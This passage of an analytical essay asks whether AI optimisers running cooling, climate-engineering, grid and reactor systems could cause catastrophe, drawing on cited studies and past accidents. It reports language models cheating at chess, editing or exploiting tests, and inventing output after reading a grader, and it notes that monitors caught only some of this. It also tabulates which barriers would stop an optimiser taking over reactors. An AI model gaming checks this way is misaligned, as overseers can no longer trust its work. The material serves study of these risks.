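| Best half | 0.80 | at least +0.25 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | no worse than −0.06 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | no worse than −4.1 |

An agent that improves on human practice a little is certain to help. One that stays in the situations with the top 1% of proxy scores could still help, but the correlation between proxy and true reward no longer guarantees it. A few rare situations with a high proxy score and a terrible true reward, such as the blocked ramp, would hardly have affected that correlation.

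Developers usually keep a language model close to its original behaviour by penalising departures in its choice of action at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the penalty should instead apply to departures in the situations it reaches. A car that stops on a ramp has taken only one unusual action, but it may then sit for an hour where human drivers almost never sit. In their experiments, penalising situations gave higher true reward than penalising actions in every environment, and the action penalty was difficult to tune in some environments.

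This is encouraging for a utility, since decades of records show how operators run a grid. Someone would still have to choose the strength of the penalty, and the true correlation is unknown in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues also doubt the value of fixed constraints, which they argue only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. That seems fair for a constraint like "don't harm the community", but less so for "never let this line carry more than its rated current", because engineers know the right limit much better than the right objective.

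In language models, the decline can be gradual. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reviews work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised models against a learned score and tracked a second, better score that stood in for people's judgement. When the system simply picked the top-scoring answer from a batch, the better score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. It rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls. If every system behaved like this, engineers could plot the curve early and stop near the top. The survey calls the eventual decline a "structural guarantee", which is too strong. The theorems on omitted variables need conditions that a given system may not meet, and four of the proxies above showed no decline.

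### General-purpose models given one task

Unlike a chess engine, a language model can look for ways to win outside the game. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had several models play chess. As Fortune (2025) reported, the models had to beat a strong chess program and could enter commands on the computer that ran the game. Many cheated by getting help from a chess engine or altering the game, and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, were quick to do so. The models' objective was as narrow as a chess engine's, but their broader competence and access to the computer gave them new ways to pursue it.

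In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens in programming. They altered the automatic tests for existing tasks to contradict the written descriptions, then told the models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. A solution that follows the description cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating. On tasks from large, realistic software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected the wrong answer, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained puzzles with one wrong test, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

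The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated on the puzzles. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in as many as 92% of cases under a looser instruction and in 1% under the strictest. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. One of the looser instructions told the model to pass all the tests, so cheating could be seen partly as obedience. However, both models still cheated in more than 85% of cases under another version that left out that demand.

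In the larger projects, strict wording helped much less, and GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under a strict instruction. Giving it a way to stop and ask for human help reduced the rate to 9%, but the same option barely changed the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, though the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them preserved most of their performance on ordinary tasks and stopped those that cheated mainly by editing the tests, as the Claude models did. OpenAI's models cheated in a wider variety of ways, so this prevented less of their cheating.

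These results suggest that limiting what a model can access works better than perfecting its instructions, at least where the two can be compared. A file permission works the same way however the model interprets its instructions. Supervision was less effective. When Zhong and colleagues used other language models to look for cheating, the monitors caught 86–89% of it on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the realistic projects.

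The link with capability is weaker here than in the traffic simulator. Overall, models that were better at programming generally cheated more. But Anthropic's newer and more capable models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so developers' training choices can outweigh this trend.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026), the newest of these studies, investigates where the behaviour comes from. The researchers built eight settings, five of which have nothing to do with programming. In one, a sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent must give every customer a link for rating its work, and the test is whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. All the leading models they tested exploited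 such gaps at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least.

They then compared four pairs of open models, before and after the training that teaches a model to reason at length by rewarding correct answers. Cheating rates rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that began at 10% would end between 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which would make sense if the training consisted largely of mathematics and code. Letting a model think for longer had a weak effect. All six models with adjustable effort cheated more at the high setting than at the low one, but in three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

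Part of the rise is due to greater competence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so the comparison can't fully separate a greater willingness to cheat from a greater ability. Two of the measures are also biased slightly upward. The customer service score is the difference between two rates, with negative values counted as zero, so chance alone raises it. With 100 conversations of each kind and a true rate of 20% for both, an honest agent would score about 2% on average.

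One transcript bears on the dispute between Pinker and Russell. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format, and invented a summary. A system that can work this out surely also understands that nobody wants a summary of a missing article. Russell is therefore right that a machine can understand what people want and act on the score instead, even when its instructions are in ordinary language. A further result gives Pinker some support. When the researchers explicitly forbade the trick, cheating fell almost to zero in the sales setting, though it fell much less in the programming settings. However, developers of a real system would have to know the trick in advance to forbid it.

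The models rank differently in the two studies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is among the most honest in one and the worst of its family in the other. A cheating rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, so the percentages will date quickly.

### Failing to hold a quantity steady

A climate or grid controller mostly has to keep something near a target, where too much is as bad as too little. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on this kind of task. Each model attempted each task ten times. An attempt lasted 100 steps, and at each step the model received the current level and its recent rewards and replied with a number.

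Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to hold steady. When they had two independent quantities, they often held both steady for a while and then increased one without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini had a target of 100 and finished almost 11,000 above it, with the amount it added still growing. Its second-last action earned 325 points for consumption and lost nearly 110,000 for overshooting.

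Another task had diminishing returns, like the earlier example of dividing electricity between carbon removal and everything else. The model had ten units to share between two uses at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared them sensibly at first, then gave all ten to the first use from step 11 until the end. The totals were 1,076 and 154, whereas an even split would have given 615 each. At the last step, the model gained about 1 point from the extra units and lost 460 points for the imbalance.

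This failure differs from the one in the theorem about omitted variables, though the two look similar. The score left nothing out, and the models did terribly on it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that it isn't true specification gaming and suggest that the models may have been imitating their own recent answers. A better optimiser would have stopped, so more capability ought to help here, whereas it hurt in the traffic simulator. A controller could plausibly fail in either way.

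The evidence is weak. The two models were small and are now old, and the researchers selected runs that illustrate failures and reported no overall failure rates. An engineer also has no reason to use a chatbot to keep a value near a target, since a thermostat already does this well.

### Why most of the cases were harmless

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* points out that most published examples of reward hacking did no real damage. This is partly because researchers deliberately use games and simulators, where failures do no harm, and would not connect an agent they expected to misbehave to a real highway. The lack of damage in these settings is therefore poor evidence that the same behaviour would be harmless elsewhere.

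The record is also a poor guide to how often these failures happen, because researchers write up amusing failures but rarely report proxies that work as intended. In *ImpossibleBench*, cheating was the only way to pass, which is useful for measuring the tendency to cheat but unlike most work. Nobody can use these rates to estimate the chance that a controller in use would find a harmful plan on a given day.

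The experiments give solid support to the first two of the five premises. Even careful people can easily write objectives that leave something out, and systems of very different kinds find plans that exploit the omission. More capable systems often find worse plans, though training and instructions can counteract this.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about the physical reach that a catastrophe scenario requires, or about harm at global scale. In the traffic simulator, the worst possible outcome is a long queue on a ramp. A more capable agent could make the queue longer, but it couldn't cause a blackout, because the simulator doesn't include a power grid.

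## Climate and energy controllers that exist

Unlike agents in games and simulators, real controllers act on physical equipment, and the engineers who install them restrict what they can do.

| Controller | Objective | Reach | Limits | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data-centre cooling | Use less energy | Cooling equipment at several sites | Two sets of safety limits, one held on site | Site operators |
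| Commercial cooling agent | Use less energy | Twelve settings at one plant | 83 written constraints | Building managers and the older control system |
| Simulated aerosol injection | Three temperature targets | A climate model | A few injection sites | The researchers |
| Grid contest agents | Run the network cheaply | A simulated network | Automatic line disconnection, waiting times | The organisers |
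| Power dispatch software | Meet demand at least cost | Generators across a region | Line and plant ratings | Control-room and plant staff |

### Cooling buildings

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that advised data-centre operators on cooling, and by 2018 it controlled the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use. It discards settings whose effects it can't predict confidently, then picks the ones that should use the least energy within its safety limits. A control system at the data centre checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, which returns the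 plant to conventional rules.

The operators themselves had asked for automatic control because, although they had learned useful things from the advice, carrying it out took too much effort. Gwern had predicted that advisory systems would give way to agents because waiting for people is slow.

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the advisory system cut cooling energy by around 40%. Gamble and Gao report savings of about 30% under automatic control, up from 12% at its launch nine months earlier. The two figures may not share a baseline, but Gamble and Gao say they deliberately confined the automatic system to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

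*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a building-management company, describes a similar system in more detail. The agent ran the machinery that chills water for air conditioning, first on a university campus and then in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It learned from the results of its own actions, and its reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy used.

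On its own, that reward is as defective as the climate controller's formula, because the agent could get the best possible score, zero, by switching the plant off and letting the clinic overheat. Only the constraints require the agent to keep the clinic cool. There were 59 constraints on the agent's settings and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards.

At each step the agent considers up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the first group of constraints. Several neural networks predict the consequences of each combination, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. A combination survives only if

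$$\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the predicted sensor reading, $\sigma_c$ the uncertainty, $u$ the limit and $\alpha$ the degree of caution. Among the survivors the agent normally picks the one with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, the same sum for energy. In the following invented example, $\alpha$ is 1 and the chilled water must stay at or below 8 °C.

| Settings | Predicted energy (kWh) | Predicted water temperature (°C) | Result |
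|---|---|---|---|
| Everything off | 0 | 16 ± 1 | Rejected |
| One chiller, running gently | 90 ± 5 | 7.6 ± 0.6 | Rejected, since it might reach 8.2 |
| One chiller, running normally | 100 ± 5 | 6.8 ± 0.5 | Allowed, counted as 105 |
| An unusual mix of equipment | 95 ± 20 | 7.0 ± 0.4 | Allowed, counted as 115 |

The agent runs one chiller normally. It rejects the unusual mix, which would probably use less energy, because the prediction is so uncertain. This resembles the caution that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, although the agent occasionally tries an uncertain setting within the constraints to learn from it.

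The filter depends on both the predictions and the constraints, and both had problems. At first the neural networks' predictions did not take the settings into account, because the old rules had rarely varied them and the historical data showed little about their effects. Building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was unacceptable, but they found it very hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of the constraints they wrote conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action.

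So Laidlaw and colleagues' worry that constraints only move the difficulty applies even to a chiller plant. Going by the mathematics, a safe objective for a small domain could be short, and an engineer could perhaps write it in an afternoon, but in this case it took much longer to find out what the objective should contain.

The agent and Trane's existing rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The agent used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed complex, and it broke the sensor limits about as often as the rules did. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, so the savings over a full year could differ. Engineers had tuned the existing rules before the trials, which made them harder to beat.

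*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) still treats these two trials as the evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they fall short of a broad, lasting rollout. It leaves out Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source showing that they use reinforcement learning rather than ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their algorithm as similar to Google's. The distinction matters little for the catastrophe scenarios, because both systems are optimisers that search only among settings for cooling equipment.

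When the commercial agent finds no safe action, it hands control back to the old rules and the building carries on much as before.

### Holding a simulated planet at its target temperature

Handing control to a machine would be far more dangerous if the machine were cooling the whole planet. Climate scientists have written controllers for this but have run them only in climate models, and no algorithm controls the real climate.

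These controllers also work on a different quantity from Russell's imagined one. They leave carbon dioxide alone and hold down the temperature by stratospheric aerosol injection, which would imitate a volcanic eruption by putting sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Two sets of simulations are especially well known. GLENS keeps temperatures near their 2020 level until the end of the century while greenhouse gas emissions soar. ARISE-SAI begins injecting in 2035, under more moderate emissions, and aims for about 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level. Both use a feedback loop that runs once a year:

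1. The climate model simulates a year, which gives an average temperature for each latitude.
2. The controller reduces these temperatures to three numbers: the global average, the contrast between the hemispheres and the contrast between the equator and the poles.
3. It subtracts the target for each number to get three errors.
4. A fixed formula converts the errors, both this year's and those accumulated so far, into amounts to inject at four latitudes.
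5. The model simulates the next year with those injections.

*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) describes how a similar loop could work outside a model, with satellites measuring temperatures and the amount of aerosol. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) cites a comparison in which researchers ran the same strategy in a British and an American climate model. Using two models makes the results less likely to depend on the quirks of one, but it doesn't replace a test on the Earth.

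A simplified loop for the global average shows why feedback is attractive. Let $e$ be the number of degrees above the target and $u$ the yearly injection in millions of tonnes. Each year the controller sets

$$u_{\text{next}} = u + 5e,$$

and never goes below zero. Suppose that without injection the world would stay 0.4 °C too warm, and that the designers expect each million tonnes to cool it by 0.1 °C within the year.

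| Year | Error if the designers are right | Error if the aerosol is half as effective | Error if it is five times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| 2 | +0.10 | +0.23 | +0.40 |
| 3 | +0.05 | +0.17 | −0.60 |

The control loop approaches its target even when the designers have overestimated the aerosol's cooling effect by a factor of two. If they have underestimated it by a factor of five, the planet swings between too warm and too cold every year. Scientists know the effect of sulphur more accurately than that, and they would choose a formula that responds less strongly if they didn't. Such a failure would still be serious and planetary in scale, and the controller would not need to be intelligent to cause it.

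The loop isn't an optimiser, since the formula doesn't search for anything, but its targets still leave out a great deal. They describe temperature by latitude $\psi$ alone, roughly as

$$T(\psi) \approx T_0 + T_1 \sin\psi + T_2\,\tfrac{1}{2}(3\sin^2\psi - 1).$$

If part of India became a degree warmer and an equal area of the Sahara at the same latitude became a degree cooler, none of the three numbers would change. None of them measures rainfall, either. Dimming sunlight enough to cancel greenhouse warming tends to reduce rainfall worldwide, and the aerosol also heats the stratosphere, which changes where the rain falls. A controller could therefore meet all its targets in a year when the monsoon failed. The oceans would also keep acidifying, because dimming sunlight doesn't remove the carbon dioxide.

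*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* suggests also penalising the effort of control. For example, a controller could minimise $e^2 + \lambda u^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to limiting injection. In the first case above, cancelling the warming completely takes 4 million tonnes a year. With $\lambda = 0.0025$, the controller would inject 3.2 million tonnes a year and leave the world 0.08 °C too warm. This reduces side effects a little, but only because it reduces injection overall, and the penalty contains no information about who is losing rainfall.

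*On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) argues that the aims of climate engineering projects are usually stated only in words. It states one mathematically and solves the resulting problem for the simplest possible climate model, which treats the Earth as a single point. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) proposes that an agent could learn to choose aerosol injections by training on a fast approximation of a climate model. Because such an agent would be an optimiser, it might exploit errors in the approximation, as other agents have exploited errors in games, and its plans would then fail in a more accurate model. Even so, it could choose only how much aerosol to inject and where.

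The greatest danger of stratospheric aerosol injection may come from stopping it. The aerosol falls out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If injections had been masking 1 °C of warming and then ended permanently, most of that degree would arrive within a decade or so, several times faster than the world is warming now. In the GLENS simulations, the aerosol is masking several degrees by the end of the century. A break of a few weeks would do little harm, so an operator with spare aircraft could restart in time. An interruption caused by war or economic collapse might last much longer.

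Contrary to the usual reasoning about off switches, the longer the controller succeeds while emissions continue, the more harm people would do by switching it off. Its three targets don't measure this growing risk. A machine with almost no competence could contribute to a global disaster in this way, though only after people had decided to make the climate depend on it.

### Running an electricity grid

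A power grid can't be switched off for safety without harming the people it serves, so it is a hard place to try out a learning agent. Reinforcement learning depends on trial and error, which nobody can allow on a real network. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that RTE, which operates France's transmission network, created the Learning to Run a Power Network contests partly for this reason.

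The first contest, in 2019, used a small simulated network with 20 lines. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concluded that learned controllers were feasible but still far from optimal. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the 2020 contests, which attracted over 300 participants. Each agent had to run a simulated network for a week in five-minute steps while keeping costs down. It could reroute power cheaply by changing the connections at substations, or pay to change how much the generators produced. The run ended as soon as any customer lost supply. In one version, a hostile program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, while in the other, the agents met mixes of renewable energy that they hadn't seen in training.

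Unlike the coding agent in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which loosens the safety limits, an agent in this contest can't change them. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and none of the agent's more than 70,000 possible switching actions can change that rule. The agent also has to wait several hours before reconnecting a lost line, and it can't act on the same equipment too often.

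A score of 0 meant doing no better than an agent that took no action. Keeping everyone supplied for the whole week earned 80, and saving money could add up to 20 more. The winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 59 against the hostile program and 51 with the unfamiliar energy mixes, while a hand-written expert system scored about 25. Since a week without a blackout earned at least 80, even the winner must have had blackouts in some of the 24 test weeks. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), which introduced a later round, called the results encouraging. They were encouraging as research, but no grid operator would let a controller with that record run its network. Marot and colleagues expected industry to use such agents to recommend actions to human operators.

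Grid operators already use a more conventional kind of optimiser. In the large American electricity markets, dispatch software recalculates every five minutes how much each power station should generate to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading any line. The largest of these markets serves more than 60 million people, so its software is probably the closest thing in use to the "energy optimiser" of the scenarios. If the software minimised cost alone, it would schedule no generation, so operators require supply to match demand and set a very high price on any shortfall.

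The software sends each power station a target output, which staff at the station or in the control room can refuse. Separate relays disconnect overloaded equipment regardless of what the software calculates. A bad schedule could still contribute to a blackout, but the software has no way to take a power station from its owner. Programs of this kind, along with faster automatic controls that hold the frequency steady, still do most of the automatic balancing on transmission grids in 2026, while machine-learning systems mostly forecast and advise.

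### Protecting a reactor from its controller

In the energy scenario, the optimiser takes over nuclear power stations, which have much stronger barriers than the rest of the grid. A nuclear plant has control systems that adjust pumps and valves to keep it running smoothly, and a separate protection system, an interlock that shuts the reactor down if a measurement such as pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit. American regulations require the two to be separate enough that the protection system still works if part of a control system fails. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods fall and stop the chain reaction whenever the current is cut, including during a power failure.

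A typical protection system has four independent measuring channels and acts if any two of them detect a problem. Suppose each channel misses a real problem 1% of the time. The system fails only if at least three channels miss it at once, and the probability of that is

$$4 \times 0.01^3 \times 0.99 + 0.01^4 \approx 0.000004,$$

or about four in a million. The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If a shared fault, such as the same software error in all four, disabled the whole system once in every 10,000 emergencies, that fault would be about 25 times as likely as all the independent failures together. For this reason designers often add a backup that works on a different principle.

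Plants also isolate these systems from their office networks and the internet. When data has to leave, they can send it through hardware that physically allows traffic in only one direction. A grid controller could then receive a plant's output figures but couldn't send a command back.

CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, sorts AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. An AI control or protection algorithm belongs in the most demanding group, since people may not have time to check its output before it takes effect. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) described the paper as the first set of principles on AI in the nuclear sector that regulators from different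 countries had produced together.

Nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, so an engineer couldn't include that probability in a calculation like the one above. The regulators instead recommend pairing the AI with the simplest possible conventional technology, which can keep its outputs within a safe range, so that the plant stays safe even if the AI fails in a way no one predicted. They add that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so great that using AI would be very hard to justify. The paper sets out principles rather than requirements. Google's cooling system uses the same approach, with a simpler on-site system that can override the AI.

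American policy has since moved towards reactors run by fewer people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued Part 53, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors, which it announced in March (NRC, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, the rule allows smaller staffs and remote operation. A proposed rule, Part 57, covers microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* says that applicants could include features enabling "off site or autonomous operation", and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The formal notice, NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), appeared on 1 May, and the final rule is due by 23 November 2026.

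The proposal would not in itself approve the use of AI to run reactors. An autonomous microreactor might have only conventional automation and a core that physically shuts itself down when it overheats. The reactors would also have to be small enough for their worst accidents to be tolerable. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, each reactor could contain at most 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel, and an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen.

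Remote operation requires a connection that designers deliberately left out of older stations. A hundred microreactors of 10 megawatts each have the same capacity as one large station. If one centre ran them all, a single fault or intrusion there could shut them all down, even if each reactor stayed safe. The dose limit covers the radiation from one reactor, not the loss of a thousand megawatts. The proposed rule would require a cybersecurity programme, and how strict it is will matter more for a fleet than for a single reactor.

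### Which steps of a takeover the barriers stop

| Step | Main barrier | What the barrier leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Command a station from outside | Isolated control networks | Ordinary requests for more or less power, which staff may accept |
| Push the reactor beyond its limits | Separate protection system | Poor decisions within the limits |
| Keep it running against the operators' will | Manual shutdown that doesn't depend on the control software | Persuading the operators not to use it |
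| Force it to shut down | Very little, by design | Disturbing the grid until the station disconnects |
| Deprive it of outside power | Backup generators and batteries | An outage that outlasts them |

The barriers are designed to make it easy to stop a reactor and hard to force one to run. An optimiser scored on maximising generating capacity would have to get through the strongest of them, and any operator could still shut the station down by hand. An optimiser scored on reducing a whole region's energy use would score better if the station closed. The protection system would not prevent that and would be more likely to help, since it shuts the reactor down whenever its measurements look wrong.

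Barriers between machines also do little to stop an AI system from influencing people. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that operators may come to trust an AI system that usually works well, stop checking it and so cease to be an effective backup. They also describe an AI system that analyses maintenance records and recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbines. The turbines then trip more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. The AI system never sends a command to the reactor, and it does not need to understand the operators, as it would to pressure them deliberately. The harm requires only that staff follow a mistaken recommendation about the turbines.

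The other weak point is dependence on outside power. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. In a station that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, this heat starts at nearly 200 megawatts and is still about 15 megawatts a day later. Most large reactors need pumps to remove it, and the pumps normally run on grid electricity. If the grid fails, diesel generators and batteries take over. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside supply, then a tsunami disabled most of the backups, and three reactors melted down.

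A grid controller couldn't disable a station's diesel generators, but it could cut off the outside power supply without getting past any of the station's barriers. An ordinary mistake that blacked out the region would be enough.

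## Accidents with automated systems and AI agents

A mistake of that kind blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. Nine American and seven Canadian reactors shut down automatically. Backup generators ran the pumps at stations that lost outside power, and none of the reactors melted down.

Real accidents provide evidence about what an automated system can affect, whether people intervene in time and how far harm spreads, none of which games and simulators can test. Some accidents begin when a component malfunctions. In others, a machine correctly follows a bad rule, or many automatic systems each work as designed but together produce a result that nobody intended.

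### Malfunctions that nobody understood in time

The 2003 blackout began in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. At 14:14 the software that sounded alarms stopped working. The screens still showed grid data, but nothing alerted the operators to changes, and they didn't know the alarms had failed. The main server crashed at 14:41. A backup server took over the alarm program, which was still stalled, and crashed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but they never asked the operators whether the alarms were working.

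Over the next half-hour or so, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. A neighbouring company phoned three times about a line the two companies shared, but the operators discounted such calls because their own screens looked normal. Just before 16:06 another major line overloaded and disconnected. The failure then spread as far as New York and Ontario in about seven minutes.

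Around 50 million people lost power, some of them for four days, and the estimated US cost ranges from $4 billion to $10 billion. The outage stopped spreading once the network broke into separate parts. Quebec kept its power almost everywhere. It connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily.

The machinery did not use learning or an optimiser, and it isn't clear that "malfunction" is the right description. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), investigators for NERC, which set reliability standards for the North American grid, blamed the decisions of people and organisations, such as the failure to keep trees away from the lines. They refused to name the alarm software or a tree as a cause. How accidents are sorted by cause therefore depends partly on how far back the investigators look.

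Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a clearer malfunction on 1 August 2012, which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the stock exchanges. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete, but engineers moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function without it.

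When the market opened, the new type of order activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept making trades for customer orders it had already filled. It made 4 million trades from 212 orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, which left it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

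Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, starting almost an hour and a half before trading began, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function there too, and the losses kept growing until Knight stopped sending orders.

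The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a system used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault but didn't review its other controls. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect fixing faults one at a time to fail against a capable optimiser. This approach also failed at Knight, even though its order router wasn't optimising anything.

### A faithful rule and a faulty sensor

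Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitched up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it.

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false reading soon after take-off from Jakarta, and the flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, as Boeing advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose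 down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The sensors were at fault, but the software did what its designers had specified. It used no machine learning or search. Its rule left out the obvious check of comparing the two sensors. During development, Boeing had made each push much stronger by raising the maximum movement of the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit, they used an off switch to cut the power to the motor and landed safely. The crew on the next day's Lion Air flight didn't identify the problem. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design, its certification, maintenance and the crew's response.

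Regulators had more time to respond than the pilots did. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came 19 weeks after the first. Regulators then grounded all 387 aircraft in service, and in the United States the ban lasted 20 months.

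### Automatic systems that drove each other on

On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, values them at $4.1 billion and says that a sale of this size would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

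The selling program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. The proxy became unreliable when high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, began passing the contracts to each other. Their trades raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, so the selling program sold faster.

A simplified model shows how this can escalate. Let $B$ be the trading that would happen each minute without the program, $V_t$ the total volume in minute $t$, and $k$ the number of times each contract changes hands within a minute of the program selling it. Then

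$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,k\,V_t.$$

If $k$ is 1, volume settles about 10% above $B$. If $k$ is 5, it settles at 1.8 times $B$, and if $k$ is 10, at ten times $B$. If $k$ is above about 11, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts, which can happen even if each trader behaves sensibly.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, reports that high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index had fallen nearly 990 points, or about 9%, since the start of the day.

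According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an automatic mechanism at the futures exchange stopped the fall by pausing trading for five seconds at 2.45:28 pm. It did this without identifying the program at fault. Prices then steadied and recovered, while the fund manager's program went on selling into the rising market until 2.51.

Some of the trading programs probably used optimisation or learning, but the one that regulators blamed followed a fixed rule. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported at the time that not everyone accepted the regulators' explanation. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to related offences in 2016.

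The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a better-documented case of interaction. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found no single root cause (*Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026).

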